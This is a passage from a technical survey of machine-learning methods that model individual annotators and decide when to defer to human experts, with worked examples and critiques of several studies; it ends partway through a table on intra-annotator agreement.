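They worked with 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. They clustered annotators in the 15 datasets that had more annotators than labels per item. For these, they compared models of clusters with models of individuals and with one model trained on the majority label. They also varied how much the models shared, from completely separate models to one network with an output, or a whole output layer, for each person or cluster. The table gives average F1 scores over the 15 datasets, on a scale from 0 to 100, with every class weighted equally.

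| | Modelling individuals | Modelling clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 51.8 | 61.4 |
| Shared network, one output each | 54.9 | 65.0 |
| Shared network, one output layer each | 57.2 | 64.1 |

The majority-label model averaged 52.7. Separate models for each cluster of annotators scored higher than separate models for each individual on 11 of the 15 datasets, probably because some annotators supplied far fewer labels than others. Of the 11 people who labelled tweets in Nigerian Pidgin, one contributed 7,982 labels and another only 676, too few to train a good model of that person. Clustering produced three groups, two with more than 8,000 training tweets each and one with only 1,266.

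Some of the advantage comes from comparison with models that failed to train. About 55% of the Pidgin tweets are negative, so a model that calls every tweet negative would score about 23.7. The majority-label model scored 23.5 and the separate individual models 24.0. On tweets in Mozambican Portuguese, a model that always answers "neutral" would score about 26.5, and the majority-label model scored 26.5. Belay and colleagues used the same training settings throughout and acknowledge that different approaches might need different settings.

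Without these two datasets, clustering still improves separate models by about nine points, but its benefit for a shared network with individual output layers falls from 6.9 points to 2.8. Clustering therefore helps most when the models have no other way to share what they learn.

These scores also measure how well the predictions, combined by vote across all the individuals or clusters, match the majority label of each text. A cluster model makes the same prediction for all its members, so it can reproduce the majority well while missing the differences between them. The study does not test whether a cluster model predicts one member's labels better than that member's own model.

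Assigning a person to a cluster also requires labels. If two people agree on 80% of items in the long run, their agreement on ten shared items has a standard error of 13 percentage points. If they have labelled no items in common, their agreement can't be measured directly, and Belay and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### The annotator's identity as an input

A model can take the annotator's identity as an input alongside the item and learn where people behave alike and where they differ, without groups chosen in advance. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called DeCCaF that takes this approach. One model receives the features of a case and an annotator's ID, and predicts the probability that this annotator will judge the case correctly.

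The model consists of decision trees, which split the data repeatedly, using one feature at a time. A tree might first split bank account applications by whether they came from a new email address, and learn from everyone's labels that those from new addresses are difficult. It can then split the cases by annotator if that improves the predictions. Each item needs only one person's label, because the same trees learn from all the annotators' cases.

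Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on simulated bank account applications, some of them fraudulent. A screening model raised alerts, and a team of nine simulated fraud analysts and a classifier decided which applications to reject. One randomly chosen analyst had decided each past alert, which gave about 2,900 decisions per analyst. In the alternative system, each analyst had a separate model of the same type, trained only on that analyst's decisions.

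The researchers varied the number of alerts and how much worse missing a fraud is than rejecting an honest customer. They ran 25 tests in each of the six scenarios. The table gives the weighted number of mistakes per 100 alerts, with each missed fraud counted as 1.

| Alerts | False alarms that cost as much as one missed fraud | Separate models | DeCCaF | Tests DeCCaF won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | 88 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 52% |
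| Fewer | 18 | 3.63 | 3.40 | 76% |
| Fewer | 3.5 | 11.13 | 10.20 | 96% |
| More | 88 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 84% |
| More | 18 | 3.55 | 3.19 | 100% |
| More | 3.5 | 5.23 | 4.85 | 96% |

DeCCaF was significantly better in five scenarios. The comparison was inconclusive in the first scenario, which was not one of those five, and there DeCCaF also did no better than assigning cases at random. The significance test treats the 25 tests as independent, but they reuse five sets of training data and the same team of analysts, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks.

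The larger difficulty is that the two systems also assign cases differently. Everyone had a fixed workload. The system with separate models gave each case to the person with the highest predicted accuracy who still had capacity. DeCCaF looked for the best assignment of a whole batch at once. Suppose two analysts can each take one case, and both systems predict the following accuracies.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
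|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 90% | 88% |
| Case 2 | 85% | 50% |

Assigning the cases one at a time, in order, gives case 1 to A and leaves case 2 for B, with 1.40 correct answers expected. Assigning them together gives case 1 to B and case 2 to A, with 1.73 expected. Both methods use the same predictions, so the whole gain comes from better scheduling.

Comparing the predictions themselves is a fairer test of sharing. Alves and colleagues measured how well each system ranked cases an analyst would get right above those the analyst would get wrong. The shared model was slightly better on average in most scenarios, but the margins of error overlapped. The researchers also checked whether the predicted probabilities matched how often the analysts were right. On this measure, the shared model did better when a missed fraud counted as much as 18 false alarms, and the separate models did better when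 it counted as much as 3.5.

In the two scenarios where a missed fraud counted as much as 88 false alarms, both systems ranked cases worse than chance. Yet DeCCaF made its largest proportional saving, 15%, in one of them, so that saving probably didn't come from better knowledge of which cases each analyst would get right. The experiment shows that a shared model of nine people can work at least about as well as nine separate ones, but it doesn't show how much of the saving comes from sharing. To find out, the researchers would have to give both systems the same method of assigning cases.

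The simulation may also favour sharing, since all the analysts' errors follow the same type of formula. Other people's labels should matter most when each person has few of their own, but these analysts had 2,900 decisions each. Alves and colleagues repeated the test with less training data in the scenarios where a missed fraud counted as much as 18 false alarms. DeCCaF and the separate models both got worse, and DeCCaF still did at least as well as the separate models.

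### Separate output layers on a shared network

The personal part of a neural network can go in several places. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) puts it at the end. A language model represents each text as 768 numbers, and each annotator has a small output layer, called a *head*, that predicts their label from those numbers. With two possible labels, a head has 1,538 parameters. Every label in the dataset helps train the language model, but each head is trained only on its own annotator's labels.

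The test used 27,665 social media posts that 18 people had labelled as hate speech or not, averaging about 4,800 labels each. The table compares predictions of each person's own labels and shows the time needed to train on 80% of the data.

| Design | F1 on individual labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 18 separate language models | 60.94 | 158.4 minutes |
| Shared language model, one output per person | 60.65 | 22.8 minutes |
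| Shared language model, one head per person | 63.20 | 22.3 minutes |

This comparison is more direct than the one for DeCCaF because the separate and shared designs use the same language model for the same task. Sharing improved F1 by 2.3 points, several times the variation between repeated runs, and cut training time by 86%. But the shared version with one output per person did no better than separate models, so sharing alone doesn't guarantee an improvement. The separate models were also slightly better at predicting which posts people would disagree about.

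A head can still be short of data. If an annotator's training labels include no examples of an emotion, their head can only learn to answer "no" for it. In a second dataset, 82 people had labelled the emotions in Reddit posts. Six of them had fewer than 100 labels in the training data, and the emotions were rare. The average annotator marked "fear" in 1.6% of posts. At that rate, someone with 100 labels has a 20% chance of never having used "fear", and someone with 20 has a 72% chance.

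With all 82 annotators, a vote among the heads predicted the majority label better than an ordinary model for only two of six emotions. After Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues removed the 29 people with the fewest labels, the vote did better for four of the six, although the differences were mostly within the variation between runs. The shared language model can use everyone's labels to learn to recognise fear, but each annotator's head has no group average to draw on. Adding a penalty that pulls each head towards the average head would provide one, as in partial pooling.

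### Annotator embeddings

A more compact design stores an embedding for each annotator and shares everything else, including the output layer. AART, a 2024 system that Ignatev and colleagues use for comparison, adds the annotator's embedding to the text's representation. It stores 768 numbers per person, half as many as a two-label head.

What the embedding can express depends on the layers that follow. If h(x) represents the text, u is the annotator's embedding and the output layer is a single multiplication by a table of weights W, the scores for the labels are

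W(h(x) + u) = Wh(x) + Wu.

The term Wu is the same for every text, so the embedding can make an annotator more or less inclined to use a label in general, which suits a strict or lenient rater. It can't describe someone who is strict only about jokes, or a radiologist like Ben, who misses tumours only in dense tissue. A personal head can, because it gives its own weight to each feature of the item. Embeddings can too, if further layers combine the person and the item in a more complex way. Annotator Embeddings, a 2023 system, changes how much weight the embedding gets depending on the text.

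AART's training penalizes large embeddings. When an annotator has few labels, this penalty tends to keep their embedding near zero, so the prediction stays close to what it would be without any personal information. The training also draws similar annotators' embeddings together, much as clustering does but without fixed boundaries.

### Generated adapters

The hypernetwork of Ignatev and colleagues also starts from an annotator embedding, but uses it to change how the language model processes the text, so it can represent a person who reacts unusually to particular content. For each layer of the model, the hypernetwork combines the annotator's embedding with one for the layer and generates an adapter, which consists of two thin tables of numbers, A and B. The layer uses W + BA in place of its original weights W. Training changes only the hypernetwork and its embeddings.

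The system stores only the embedding for each person, and the published parameter counts grow by roughly 700 per annotator. Separate adapters did no better than generated ones in a test with six annotators who had all labelled the same 1,120 tweets.

Ignatev and colleagues compared their accuracy with AART's published results on three datasets. The "per person" score is the average of the annotators' F1 scores, while the "all labels" score pools everyone's labels and so gives more weight to people who labelled more items. The identity-blind model learns the majority label and makes the same prediction for everyone.

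| Dataset | Measure | Identity-blind | AART embeddings | Generated adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets, 334 people | per person | 66.8 | 69.7 | 70.2 |
| | all labels | 72.0 | 77.4 | 78.1 |
| Irony, 74 people | per person | 58.6 | 59.7 | 53.2 |
| | all labels | 60.2 | 66.2 | 65.1 |
| Personally offensive tweets, 819 people | per person | 68.6 | 71.1 | 73.8 |
| | all labels | 72.0 | 80.0 | 76.2 |
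| Parameters trained | | 124.3 million | 124.9 million | 5.6 million |

Neither design is consistently better. On the irony data, generated adapters predicted individuals worse than the model that ignored annotator identity, and Ignatev and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task. On the dataset with 819 people, the two measures favour different designs. Its test set has only about three labels per person, so a single label can greatly change someone's F1, which makes the per-person average noisy.

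Generated adapters were clearly more accurate than the 2023 embedding system on the tweets labelled by 334 people (80.1% against 75.1%). The identity-blind model scored 75.7% on the same tweets, so the embeddings had not improved accuracy there. On the data labelled by six people, all three approaches were between 86% and 87% accurate.

Using generated adapters means training far fewer parameters than AART does, but the complete system is slightly larger because every prediction still needs the full language model, with its 125 million parameters. The design reduces the memory needed for training and lets a company use the same unchanged language model for other tasks. AART's personal parts are also small, making up about 0.6 million of its 124.9 million parameters for 819 people.

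### Training when people skipped most items

Sharing is most useful when each person has labelled only part of the data. Nguyen and colleagues treat the missing labels as unknown quantities and estimate them during training. Their system has a network for each annotator, a classifier and a *gating model*, which decides who should handle each item. Training alternates between two steps:

1. For each missing label, calculate how likely each possible answer is. The starting point is the prediction of that annotator's network. The system then shifts it towards the correct label, more strongly if it would probably choose this annotator for the item.
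2. Train the annotators' networks on the real labels and these probabilities, and update the classifier and the gating model.

Hemmer and colleagues, by contrast, fix their pseudo-labels before the deferral system starts training, so the system can't correct mistakes in them. But the shift in step 1 could make frequently chosen annotators look more accurate than they are.

Nguyen and colleagues removed 70% of each annotator's labels at random and averaged accuracy over different divisions of work between people and the classifier. For each item, the simplest method in the table ignores annotators who haven't labelled it.

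| Dataset | Labels left per person | No labels removed | Ignore missing labels | FixMatch pseudo-labels | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 2 simulated annotators | 15,000 | 75.38 | 67.68 | 66.52 | 71.19 |
| Colon tissue, 2 pathologists | about 1,200 | 89.49 | 87.09 | 86.92 | 88.41 |
| Mouse bone, 8 annotators | about 1,700 | 79.58 | 81.31 | 82.55 | 83.10 |

The method performed best on all three datasets. On the photographs, it recovered nearly half of the accuracy that the simplest method lost. Strangely, every method did better on the mouse-bone dataset when most of the labels were missing. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this mainly to annotators whose accuracy differed between the training and test images, which makes the dataset a poor guide to how much missing labels reduce accuracy.

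Even after the removal, each person had more than a thousand labels, so the experiment is weak evidence about annotators with only 20. The design also doesn't pool the annotators' error patterns. Each person has a full image network, so what one network learns about dense tissue or blurred cells doesn't pass directly to another. Training for the eight mouse-bone annotators took 12.8 hours on a graphics processor, less than half the 29.7 hours for the version with FixMatch, but the time and memory grow with every additional person. Nguyen and colleagues suggest grouping similar annotators or using one network that takes an annotator embedding as input.

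### Annotators who were absent from training

None of these methods has personal parameters for someone whose labels weren't in the training data. A newcomer has no confusion matrix in CoNAL, no agreement scores from which to find a cluster, and no output head or embedding. DeCCaF can accept a new annotator's number, but its trees weren't trained on it. With partial pooling, setting n to 0 gives the group mean, so every newcomer gets an estimate of 0.80, regardless of skill.

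Ignatev and colleagues suggest using the original language model for newcomers, or borrowing the embedding of a known annotator with a similar background. The first option again treats all newcomers alike. The second depends on background predicting how someone labels, but Xu and Jurgens point out that group identity often fails to predict individual behaviour. If neither option is used, the newcomer has to label some items first.

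## Adapting one model to a new annotator from examples

Once a new annotator has labelled some items, a shared model can take those examples as input, along with the item whose label it has to predict. The model needs no parameters specific to that annotator. The examples form the context set, and each contains an item, its correct label and the annotator's label.

Each example has to include the correct label, because the annotator's labels alone don't show whether the annotator makes mistakes. Suppose a radiologist labels six of ten scans "tumour". If six of the patients had tumours, the radiologist may have made no mistakes, but if only two did, at least four of the "tumour" labels were wrong.

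If a system used its own classifier's answers in place of the correct labels, it would misjudge a radiologist's accuracy. If the classifier is right on 80% of scans, a perfect radiologist would appear 80% accurate. A radiologist who made exactly the same mistakes as the classifier would appear perfect, although deferring to that person would not correct any of the classifier's errors.

### From triples to a deferral score

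Tailor and colleagues turn the context set into a deferral decision in four steps:

1. A network turns each item in the context set into its representation, and a small layer turns each of the two labels into 128 numbers.
2. A second network combines these into one code of 128 numbers for the triple.
3. The system averages the codes. The average is its summary of the annotator.
4. A third network takes the summary and the representation of the new item, and produces a score for deferring to this annotator.

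Because the codes are averaged, the order of the examples doesn't matter and their number can vary. The average can also contain much more than the annotator's overall accuracy. Suppose the code for each triple is a list of zeros with a single 1, in a position reserved for that combination of correct label and annotator's label. The average then gives the share of examples with each combination, which is enough to calculate a confusion matrix. Ten classes have 100 combinations, so this would fit into 128 numbers. The network could learn this code, but it could also learn a different one.

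Averaging gives every example the same weight, even if only a few resemble the new item. Tailor and colleagues' second version uses attention to give similar examples more weight. In a simplified form, the weight of example b is

w_b = exp(s_b) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

where s_b measures how similar the example is to the new item.

Suppose an annotator has labelled three trucks correctly and two cats wrongly, and each label is coded 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The unweighted average is 0.6. If the new item is a cat, with a similarity of 2 to the old cats and 0 to the trucks, each old cat gets a weight of 0.42 and each truck 0.06. The weighted average is then 0.17, which is a good reason not to defer to the annotator on this item. Similarly, when a new scan of dense tissue arrives, attention could give more weight to Ben's earlier scans of dense tissue, if the representation includes tissue density.

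### How the system learns to read a context set

The classifier gives each class a score, which doesn't depend on the annotator. The system defers if the deferral score is at least as high as the best class score. To train it, Tailor and colleagues convert all the scores into positive shares q that add up to 1, and minimize

L = −log q_y − 1[m = y] · log q_defer,

summed over the annotators who labelled the item. The first term raises the share of the correct class. The second raises the share of "defer", but only when the annotator was right.

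This penalty leads to the deferral rule given earlier. If class k has probability pₖ and the annotator is right with probability a, the average penalty is lowest when qₖ = pₖ/(1 + a) and q_defer = a/(1 + a). The denominators are equal, so the system defers when a is greater than the largest pₖ. If the classifier gives its top class a probability of 70% and the annotator is right 90% of the time, the shares are 0.37 and 0.47, and the system defers. If the annotator is right only half the time, the shares are 0.47 and 0.33, and the system keeps the item.

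Training uses context sets from many annotators, so the encoder learns which differences between people matter. This is a form of *meta-learning*, in which a model trains on many related tasks, here one per annotator, to adapt quickly to the next one. The approach assumes that new annotators come from the same population as those in training, which might be true of radiologists with similar training.

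Fine-tuning instead starts from a system for the average annotator and trains it for 1 to 20 steps on the context set, the new person's labelled examples. With so few examples, it is hard to adapt to the person without losing what the system learned from everyone else. The starting point also contains no information about how annotators usually differ, whereas a context encoder has already learned from comparing several annotators.

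Tailor and colleagues also tried MAML, which simulates fine-tuning during training so that later fine-tuning works better. MAML led to better choices about which items to defer than ordinary fine-tuning did, but they found it hard to keep both the classifier and the deferral decision accurate. The context encoder remained competitive with MAML.

### When annotators become alike

The main experiments used photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs in 43 classes and skin lesions in seven. Each simulated annotator was always right on one class, or on five for the traffic signs. On every other class, they knew the answer with probability p and otherwise guessed. Training used ten annotators, and the test used five of those and five new ones. The context sets had 50 examples, or 140 for the skin lesions.

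When p was 0.1, the context encoder was clearly more accurate than a system for the average annotator, and it gained more than fine-tuning did. The advantage shrank as p rose towards 0.95. The accuracies that this design gives an annotator on CIFAR-10 show why.

| p | Accuracy on the annotator's own class | On any other class | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 46% | 51% |
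| 0.8 | 100% | 82% | 84% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 95.5% | 96% |

At p = 0.1, a system given the annotator's special class can defer images from that class and keep nearly all the others. A system for the average annotator can't distinguish these two groups of images. At p = 0.95, the same information improves accuracy by 4.5 percentage points on one class in ten. But raising p also makes every annotator more accurate, so the experiment changes both accuracy and similarity between annotators. Varying the specialities while holding overall accuracy constant would isolate the effect of similarity.

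The advantage was less consistent when Tailor and colleagues limited how many items the system could defer. On traffic signs and skin lesions, the context encoder did at least as well as the average system across the limits only when the annotators were most diverse.

A separate experiment tested attention on CIFAR-100, where the task was to assign each image to one of 20 broad classes. Each annotator specialized in four of these classes and was always right on three of the five subclasses in each. Attention did better than plain averaging and much better than fine-tuning.

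This test was hard because a context set of 100 images contains, on average, one image from each subclass, and a given subclass has a 37% chance of not appearing. The annotators' overall accuracy was also only about 17% to 24%, so the system had to find the few kinds of image they were worth asking about.

### An empty context set

With no examples, fine-tuning changes nothing, so the system treats the newcomer as an average annotator. The context encoder is less predictable because its training always included examples. When Tailor and colleagues replaced the missing summary with zeros in a test on CIFAR-10, the system kept almost every image, which they consider the safe choice.

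Whether keeping the images was the better choice depends on how accurate the annotators were. The appendix gives their p as 0.95 and calls this the most diverse setting, but the main text describes 0.1 as the most diverse. Keeping the images made sense if p was 0.1, because the average annotator was then right 27% of the time, but at 0.95 the average annotator was right 96% of the time and the system may have missed a lot of useful help. Tailor and colleagues suggest using a second system, trained on the average annotator, for anyone without a context set. Another option is to leave out the examples in some rounds of training, so that the system learns what to do without them.

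### Training the encoder on few labels

A new annotator needs to supply only a context set, but the encoder itself needs many labels from the annotators in its training data. Ramgolam and colleagues reduce this requirement by combining Tailor and colleagues' approach with pseudo-labels. Their method has four stages:

1. Train an image network on the ground truth, then freeze it.
2. Train a context encoder and a predictor together. The encoder joins each image's representation to codes for its two labels, compares the examples with one another, and gives more weight to those that resemble the new image. The predictor uses the resulting summary and the new image to predict whether the annotator will label it correctly. One encoder and one predictor serve all the annotators, and FixMatch adds training signal from the images each person hasn't labelled.
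3. Predict "right" or "wrong" for every annotator on every image, and turn the predictions into pseudo-labels as Hemmer and colleagues do.
4. Train Tailor and colleagues' deferral system on these pseudo-labels, reusing the encoder.

With 20 labels from each of ten annotators, stages 2 and 3 use 200 real labels to produce half a million pseudo-labels, one per annotator for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. A new annotator doesn't need any pseudo-labels, because the deferral system directly uses the encoder's summary of their context set.

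Ramgolam and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, the German traffic signs, and Fashion-MNIST, which has small pictures of clothing in ten classes. Each of the ten simulated annotators had mastered eight of ten classes, or 34 of 43 for the traffic signs, and chose a wrong label at random on the rest. The number of labels per annotator ranged from two to 250 per class. The test used five annotators from the training data and five new ones.

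The next table gives the accuracy of the whole system with 100 labels per annotator (86 for the traffic signs). All four deferral systems learned from the pseudo-labels.

| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 90.4% | 76.3% | 74.8% |
| Annotator alone | 82.0% | 82.0% | 86.9% |
| Deferral, average annotator | 91.8% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| Deferral, fine-tuned | 92.5% | 85.8% | 91.6% |
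| Deferral, context encoder with averaging | 93.2% | 89.1% | 92.9% |
| Deferral, context encoder with attention | 93.1% | 88.8% | 92.9% |

These results were close to those of systems trained on the annotators' real labels for every image. The context encoders also chose better images to defer. On CIFAR-10, the annotators were right on about 89% of the images that the encoders deferred to them, compared with 82% of all images.

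Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 came from deferring to an annotator in the first place. The system for the average annotator was 9.5 points better than the classifier alone, and taking the specific annotator into account added about three more. Fine-tuning with the same examples added nothing on this dataset.

The size of the total gain also depends on the classifier being deliberately weak. Ramgolam and colleagues used a small one because a large network would be nearly perfect on CIFAR-10 and leave nothing to defer. But the method already uses a large network to produce the pseudo-labels, and in a real application the hospital would presumably use its best network to make the diagnoses.

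In the hardest setting, each training annotator supplied 20 labels. At test time, however, every context set had 50 examples, so the experiment doesn't show that the system can adapt to a new annotator from only 20.

### Weak annotators

Ramgolam and colleagues also varied how many CIFAR-10 classes each annotator had mastered. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with using the classifier alone.

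| Classes the annotator always gets right | Average annotator | Fine-tuned | Encoder with averaging | Encoder with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −11.8 | −12.3 | −0.9 | −3.6 |
| 5 | −3.8 | −4.1 | +4.4 | +4.9 |
| 8 | +9.3 | +9.4 | +12.9 | +12.7 |

With annotators who had mastered only two classes, every system did worse than the classifier alone. A system with that same classifier could have avoided any loss by never deferring, so the losses must come from deferring images the system should have kept, from a classifier that got worse during joint training, or from both. Systems that had information about the individual annotator lost much less, and with annotators who had mastered five classes, that information turned a loss into a gain. A hospital that doesn't know how good its annotators are should still compare the whole system with the classifier alone before using the system.

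### How far the simulation can be trusted

The simulated annotators fit the method unusually well because, when they erred, they chose among the wrong labels at random, which is also how the method creates its pseudo-labels. The experiment therefore can't show how much harm comes from ignoring which mistake a person makes, a distinction that mattered in the earlier example of wolves and huskies.

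The simulated annotators were also easy to identify. If someone is always right on eight classes and always wrong on two, two labels per class are enough to find the weak classes by counting. The reported accuracy of 82.0% suggests that the annotators sometimes guessed correctly, since guessing at random among all ten labels on the weak classes would give 80% + 20% × 0.1 = 82%. Even then, the chance of guessing both labels in a weak class correctly is only 1%. Two labels per class are far less informative for annotators who are right 90% of the time on some classes and 50% on others, as the earlier calculation for small samples showed.

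The mistakes depended only on the class, so the image contained no further information about them. It is therefore not surprising that the results approached their upper limit after so few labels, or that attention did no better than averaging. A confusion matrix with a Beta or Dirichlet prior might have done just as well, but Ramgolam and colleagues didn't include one. They also didn't train the deferral system on the few real labels alone, which would have shown how much the pseudo-labels contributed.

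Ramgolam and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on consistent initial labels, with the annotator always right or always wrong about a given kind of item. A few exceptions among the first labels can do disproportionate harm. If a radiologist who usually recognises a certain kind of tumour misses one of the two in the initial set, the method may spread that mistake to thousands of similar scans. They present this as a trade-off for needing so few labels. It is a serious drawback with real people, because their occasional slips are the main reason small samples mislead.

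### Annotators unlike those in training

These tests used new annotators of the same general kind as the old ones. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025) argues that existing methods for new annotators have significant limitations. A later paper from the same research group, *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* (Strong, Saha and colleagues, 2026), traces these limitations to the design of the encoders.

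If every annotator in the training data is good at vehicles and poor at animals, the deferral system can do well by learning to defer vehicles, whatever the context set contains. It will then defer the wrong images for a new annotator who is good at animals and poor at vehicles. An ordinary encoder makes this shortcut possible because each class has a fixed place in the input, so the system can learn a separate rule for each class.

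Strong and colleagues remove the identity of the classes from the decision:

1. Use the context set to estimate the annotator's accuracy on each class, along with the uncertainty of each estimate.
2. When a new item arrives, find the class that the classifier considers most probable.
3. Give the decision rule the classifier's confidence in that class and the annotator's estimated accuracy on it, but not the name of the class.

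If the classifier is 70% sure of "truck" and one annotator has labelled nine of ten trucks correctly, the rule receives the same numbers as when the classifier is 70% sure of "cat" and another annotator has labelled nine of ten cats correctly. The rule therefore makes the same decision in both cases, so what it learns from vehicle specialists also applies to animal specialists. Strong and colleagues prove that renumbering the classes never changes the rule's decision, and that ordinary encoders don't guarantee this.

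The uncertainty lets the rule distinguish between equal estimates based on different numbers of labels. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, 14 correct labels out of 18 and two out of two both give an estimated accuracy of 0.75, but the 95% interval is much narrower with 18 labels, at about 54% to 91%. If the prior matched the population exactly, the estimate alone would be enough to minimize expected mistakes. But if most annotators are better or worse than the prior implies, a trained rule can learn to correct the estimate more when it rests on only two labels.

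Strong and colleagues' method also needs fewer labels for training. It uses only the annotators' labels in the context sets, whereas Tailor and colleagues' penalty requires annotators' labels for the items on which the system practises deferring. Strong and colleagues report consistent improvements for new annotators, including those who differed from the annotators in training, on medical images and on ImageNet-16H, the distorted photographs described earlier. The ImageNet-16H labels came from real people, so those results are better evidence about human error patterns than the simulations by Tailor and colleagues and by Ramgolam and colleagues.

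This simplicity has drawbacks. Like a confusion matrix, the estimates would treat all of Ben's tumours alike, whatever the tissue. Hiding the classes also discards information that can be useful. If almost everyone mistakes wolves for huskies, an ordinary encoder could predict that a new annotator will too, even with no wolves in the context set. A rule that isn't given the class can predict this only if the prior for wolves already reflects it.

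*No Need for Learning to Defer?* uses *conformal prediction* instead of a trained deferral rule. Conformal prediction gives each item a set of plausible classes, built to contain the correct class with a chosen frequency, such as 95%. If the set has only one class, the classifier answers. Otherwise, the method defers to the annotator with the highest accuracy on past examples where both the correct label and that annotator's label are in the set.

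For an image that might be a wolf or a husky, this comparison ignores how well people recognise cats and trucks. But an annotator with 20 examples spread evenly over ten classes has only four of wolves and huskies, so the comparison is very noisy. Discarding labels other than "wolf" and "husky" can also hide mistakes. Someone who calls half of all wolves "cat" but labels every other wolf and husky correctly would score 100%.

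### Examples in a language model's prompt

For text, a large language model can replace the context encoder. The prompt lists some comments with the labels one person gave them, followed by a new comment, and the model predicts the label that person would give it. The model's parameters stay the same for everyone. This was one of the approaches in the 2025 Learning with Disagreements shared task, a competition in modelling labels that people disagree on.

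Such tasks often have no correct label, so the examples are pairs of an item and a rating. The ratings are hard to interpret without some idea of how other people would have rated the same items. If a rater has marked ten comments "not offensive", the rater may be unusually tolerant or the comments may have been harmless. A language model can tell these cases apart using its general knowledge of how people react. Where a correct label exists, including it in the prompt removes the need to guess.

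The prompt has limited room, and longer prompts take more computation to process. Twenty comments of 50 words each add 1,000 words. If a person has thousands of past labels, the developer has to choose which to include. Choosing the comments most similar to the new one serves the same purpose as attention in Tailor and colleagues' encoder. A rater's reactions to jokes help predict their reaction to another joke more than their reactions to news reports do.

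An ordinary language model has not specifically learned to imitate raters, so it may rely too much on its default answer and too little on the examples. Developers can train it on prompts built from many people's labels, with the last label of each prompt as the target. This is also meta-learning, so the model would learn, as the context encoder does, how strongly a few examples should change its prediction, at least for people like those in the training data.

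### Shared features and personal weights

Reward models can describe a person with even fewer numbers. A shared network scores each answer x on a few features φ₁(x), …, φ_d(x), which it learns from everyone's ratings. Each rater e has one weight per feature, and the predicted reward is

r_e(x) = w_e1 · φ₁(x) + … + w_ed · φ_d(x).

Raters often compare two answers instead of scoring them. The probability that rater e prefers answer a to answer b is then

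P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_e(a) − r_e(b)))).

Suppose answers have two features, brevity and warmth. Answer a scores 0.9 for brevity and 0.2 for warmth, while answer b scores 0.3 and 0.8. The table gives the predictions for two raters and for a model that uses the average of their weights.

| | Weight on brevity | Weight on warmth | Chance of preferring a |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 2.0 | 0.5 | 71% |
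| Second rater | 0.5 | 2.0 | 29% |
| Average weights | 1.25 | 1.25 | 50% |

The average model can't predict either person's choice, although both have clear preferences. Real features are learned in training and may not correspond to anything as easy to name as brevity.

To adapt to a new rater, the system keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, which can start from the average. If the rater chooses a in this example, one training step with a step size of 1 raises the weight on brevity to 1.55 and lowers the weight on warmth to 0.95. The predicted chance of preferring a rises from 50% to 59%. The weights settle after several comparisons. When there are few labels, a penalty for moving far from the average can keep the weights stable, as in partial pooling.

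This is fine-tuning with very few parameters. A personal output layer on a 256-number representation has hundreds of weights, which twenty labels can't determine, but twenty comparisons can provide useful information about two or eight weights. Raj's method, which gives each rater only a slope and an offset, is close to the smallest possible version. As long as the slope is positive, it can never predict that two people will rank the same answers differently, whereas a method that uses two or more features can.

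The same design could predict labelling mistakes if it output the chance that an annotator is right and its features described what makes items difficult. One feature might reflect tissue density, and Ben would have a negative weight on it. But the network learns its features from the people in the training data. If tissue density made no difference to any of them, the features may leave it out, and then no choice of weights could describe Ben's mistakes.

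## How well individuals are predicted, and who is predicted badly

A system can work well overall and still predict some annotators badly, which is visible only when each person is scored separately. Suppose 90 of 100 annotators agree with the majority on 90% of items, and the other ten agree on only 50%. A model that always predicts the majority's label gets 86% of all labels right, but only 50% for those ten people, which is no better than random guessing if the task has two classes.

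The same example shows why a test needs a baseline that ignores who the annotator is. A personal model that also scored 86% would have added nothing. For ratings, a simple baseline is the average rating other people gave the item. Lowmanstone and colleagues included it among 15 methods tested on 46 datasets. Most types of method beat simple averages overall, but on some datasets the item's average beat every other method.

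The test data must also match the intended use. Lowmanstone and colleagues held back single ratings, so their models had always seen at least one other rating of the same text. A hospital deciding who should read a new scan has no labels for it yet, so its test should hold back all the labels for each test scan. To test how well the system handles new readers, the hospital should hold back all the labels from some readers.

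### How often people repeat their own labels

No model can predict a person perfectly if that person labels the same item differently on different days. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked 22 people to label 96 texts as hateful or not, and to label them again two to eight weeks later. On average, people repeated 74.5% of their labels, with individuals ranging from 20.0% to 91.6%. The 20% is puzzling, because random answers would match about half the time and this person had passed every attention check.

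The repeat rate limits how accurate a model can be, but the limit is usually higher than the rate itself. Let pₖ be the probability that an annotator gives an item the label k, and suppose that the two labellings are independent. The annotator then repeats their label with probability

r = Σₖ pₖ².

The best prediction is the most probable label, which is right with probability max pₖ. This is never lower than r. For two classes, if r is the average over all items, the highest possible accuracy lies between

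r and (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2.

With r = 74.5%, the highest accuracy a model can reach is between 74.5% and 85%. It is 85% if people are equally unsure about every text and choose their more likely label 85% of the time, since 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. It is 74.5% if they are certain about 49% of the texts and choose at random between two labels for the rest. A model that predicts 80% of such labels may therefore be close to the best possible accuracy.

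*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise with four language tasks. Sixteen people labelled 50 items for each task, then did so again two weeks later. The figures in the last column come from the same reasoning, adjusted for the two tasks with three classes.

| Task | Two people agree | One person repeats their label | Upper limit on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
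| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 85% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or neither? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 82% |
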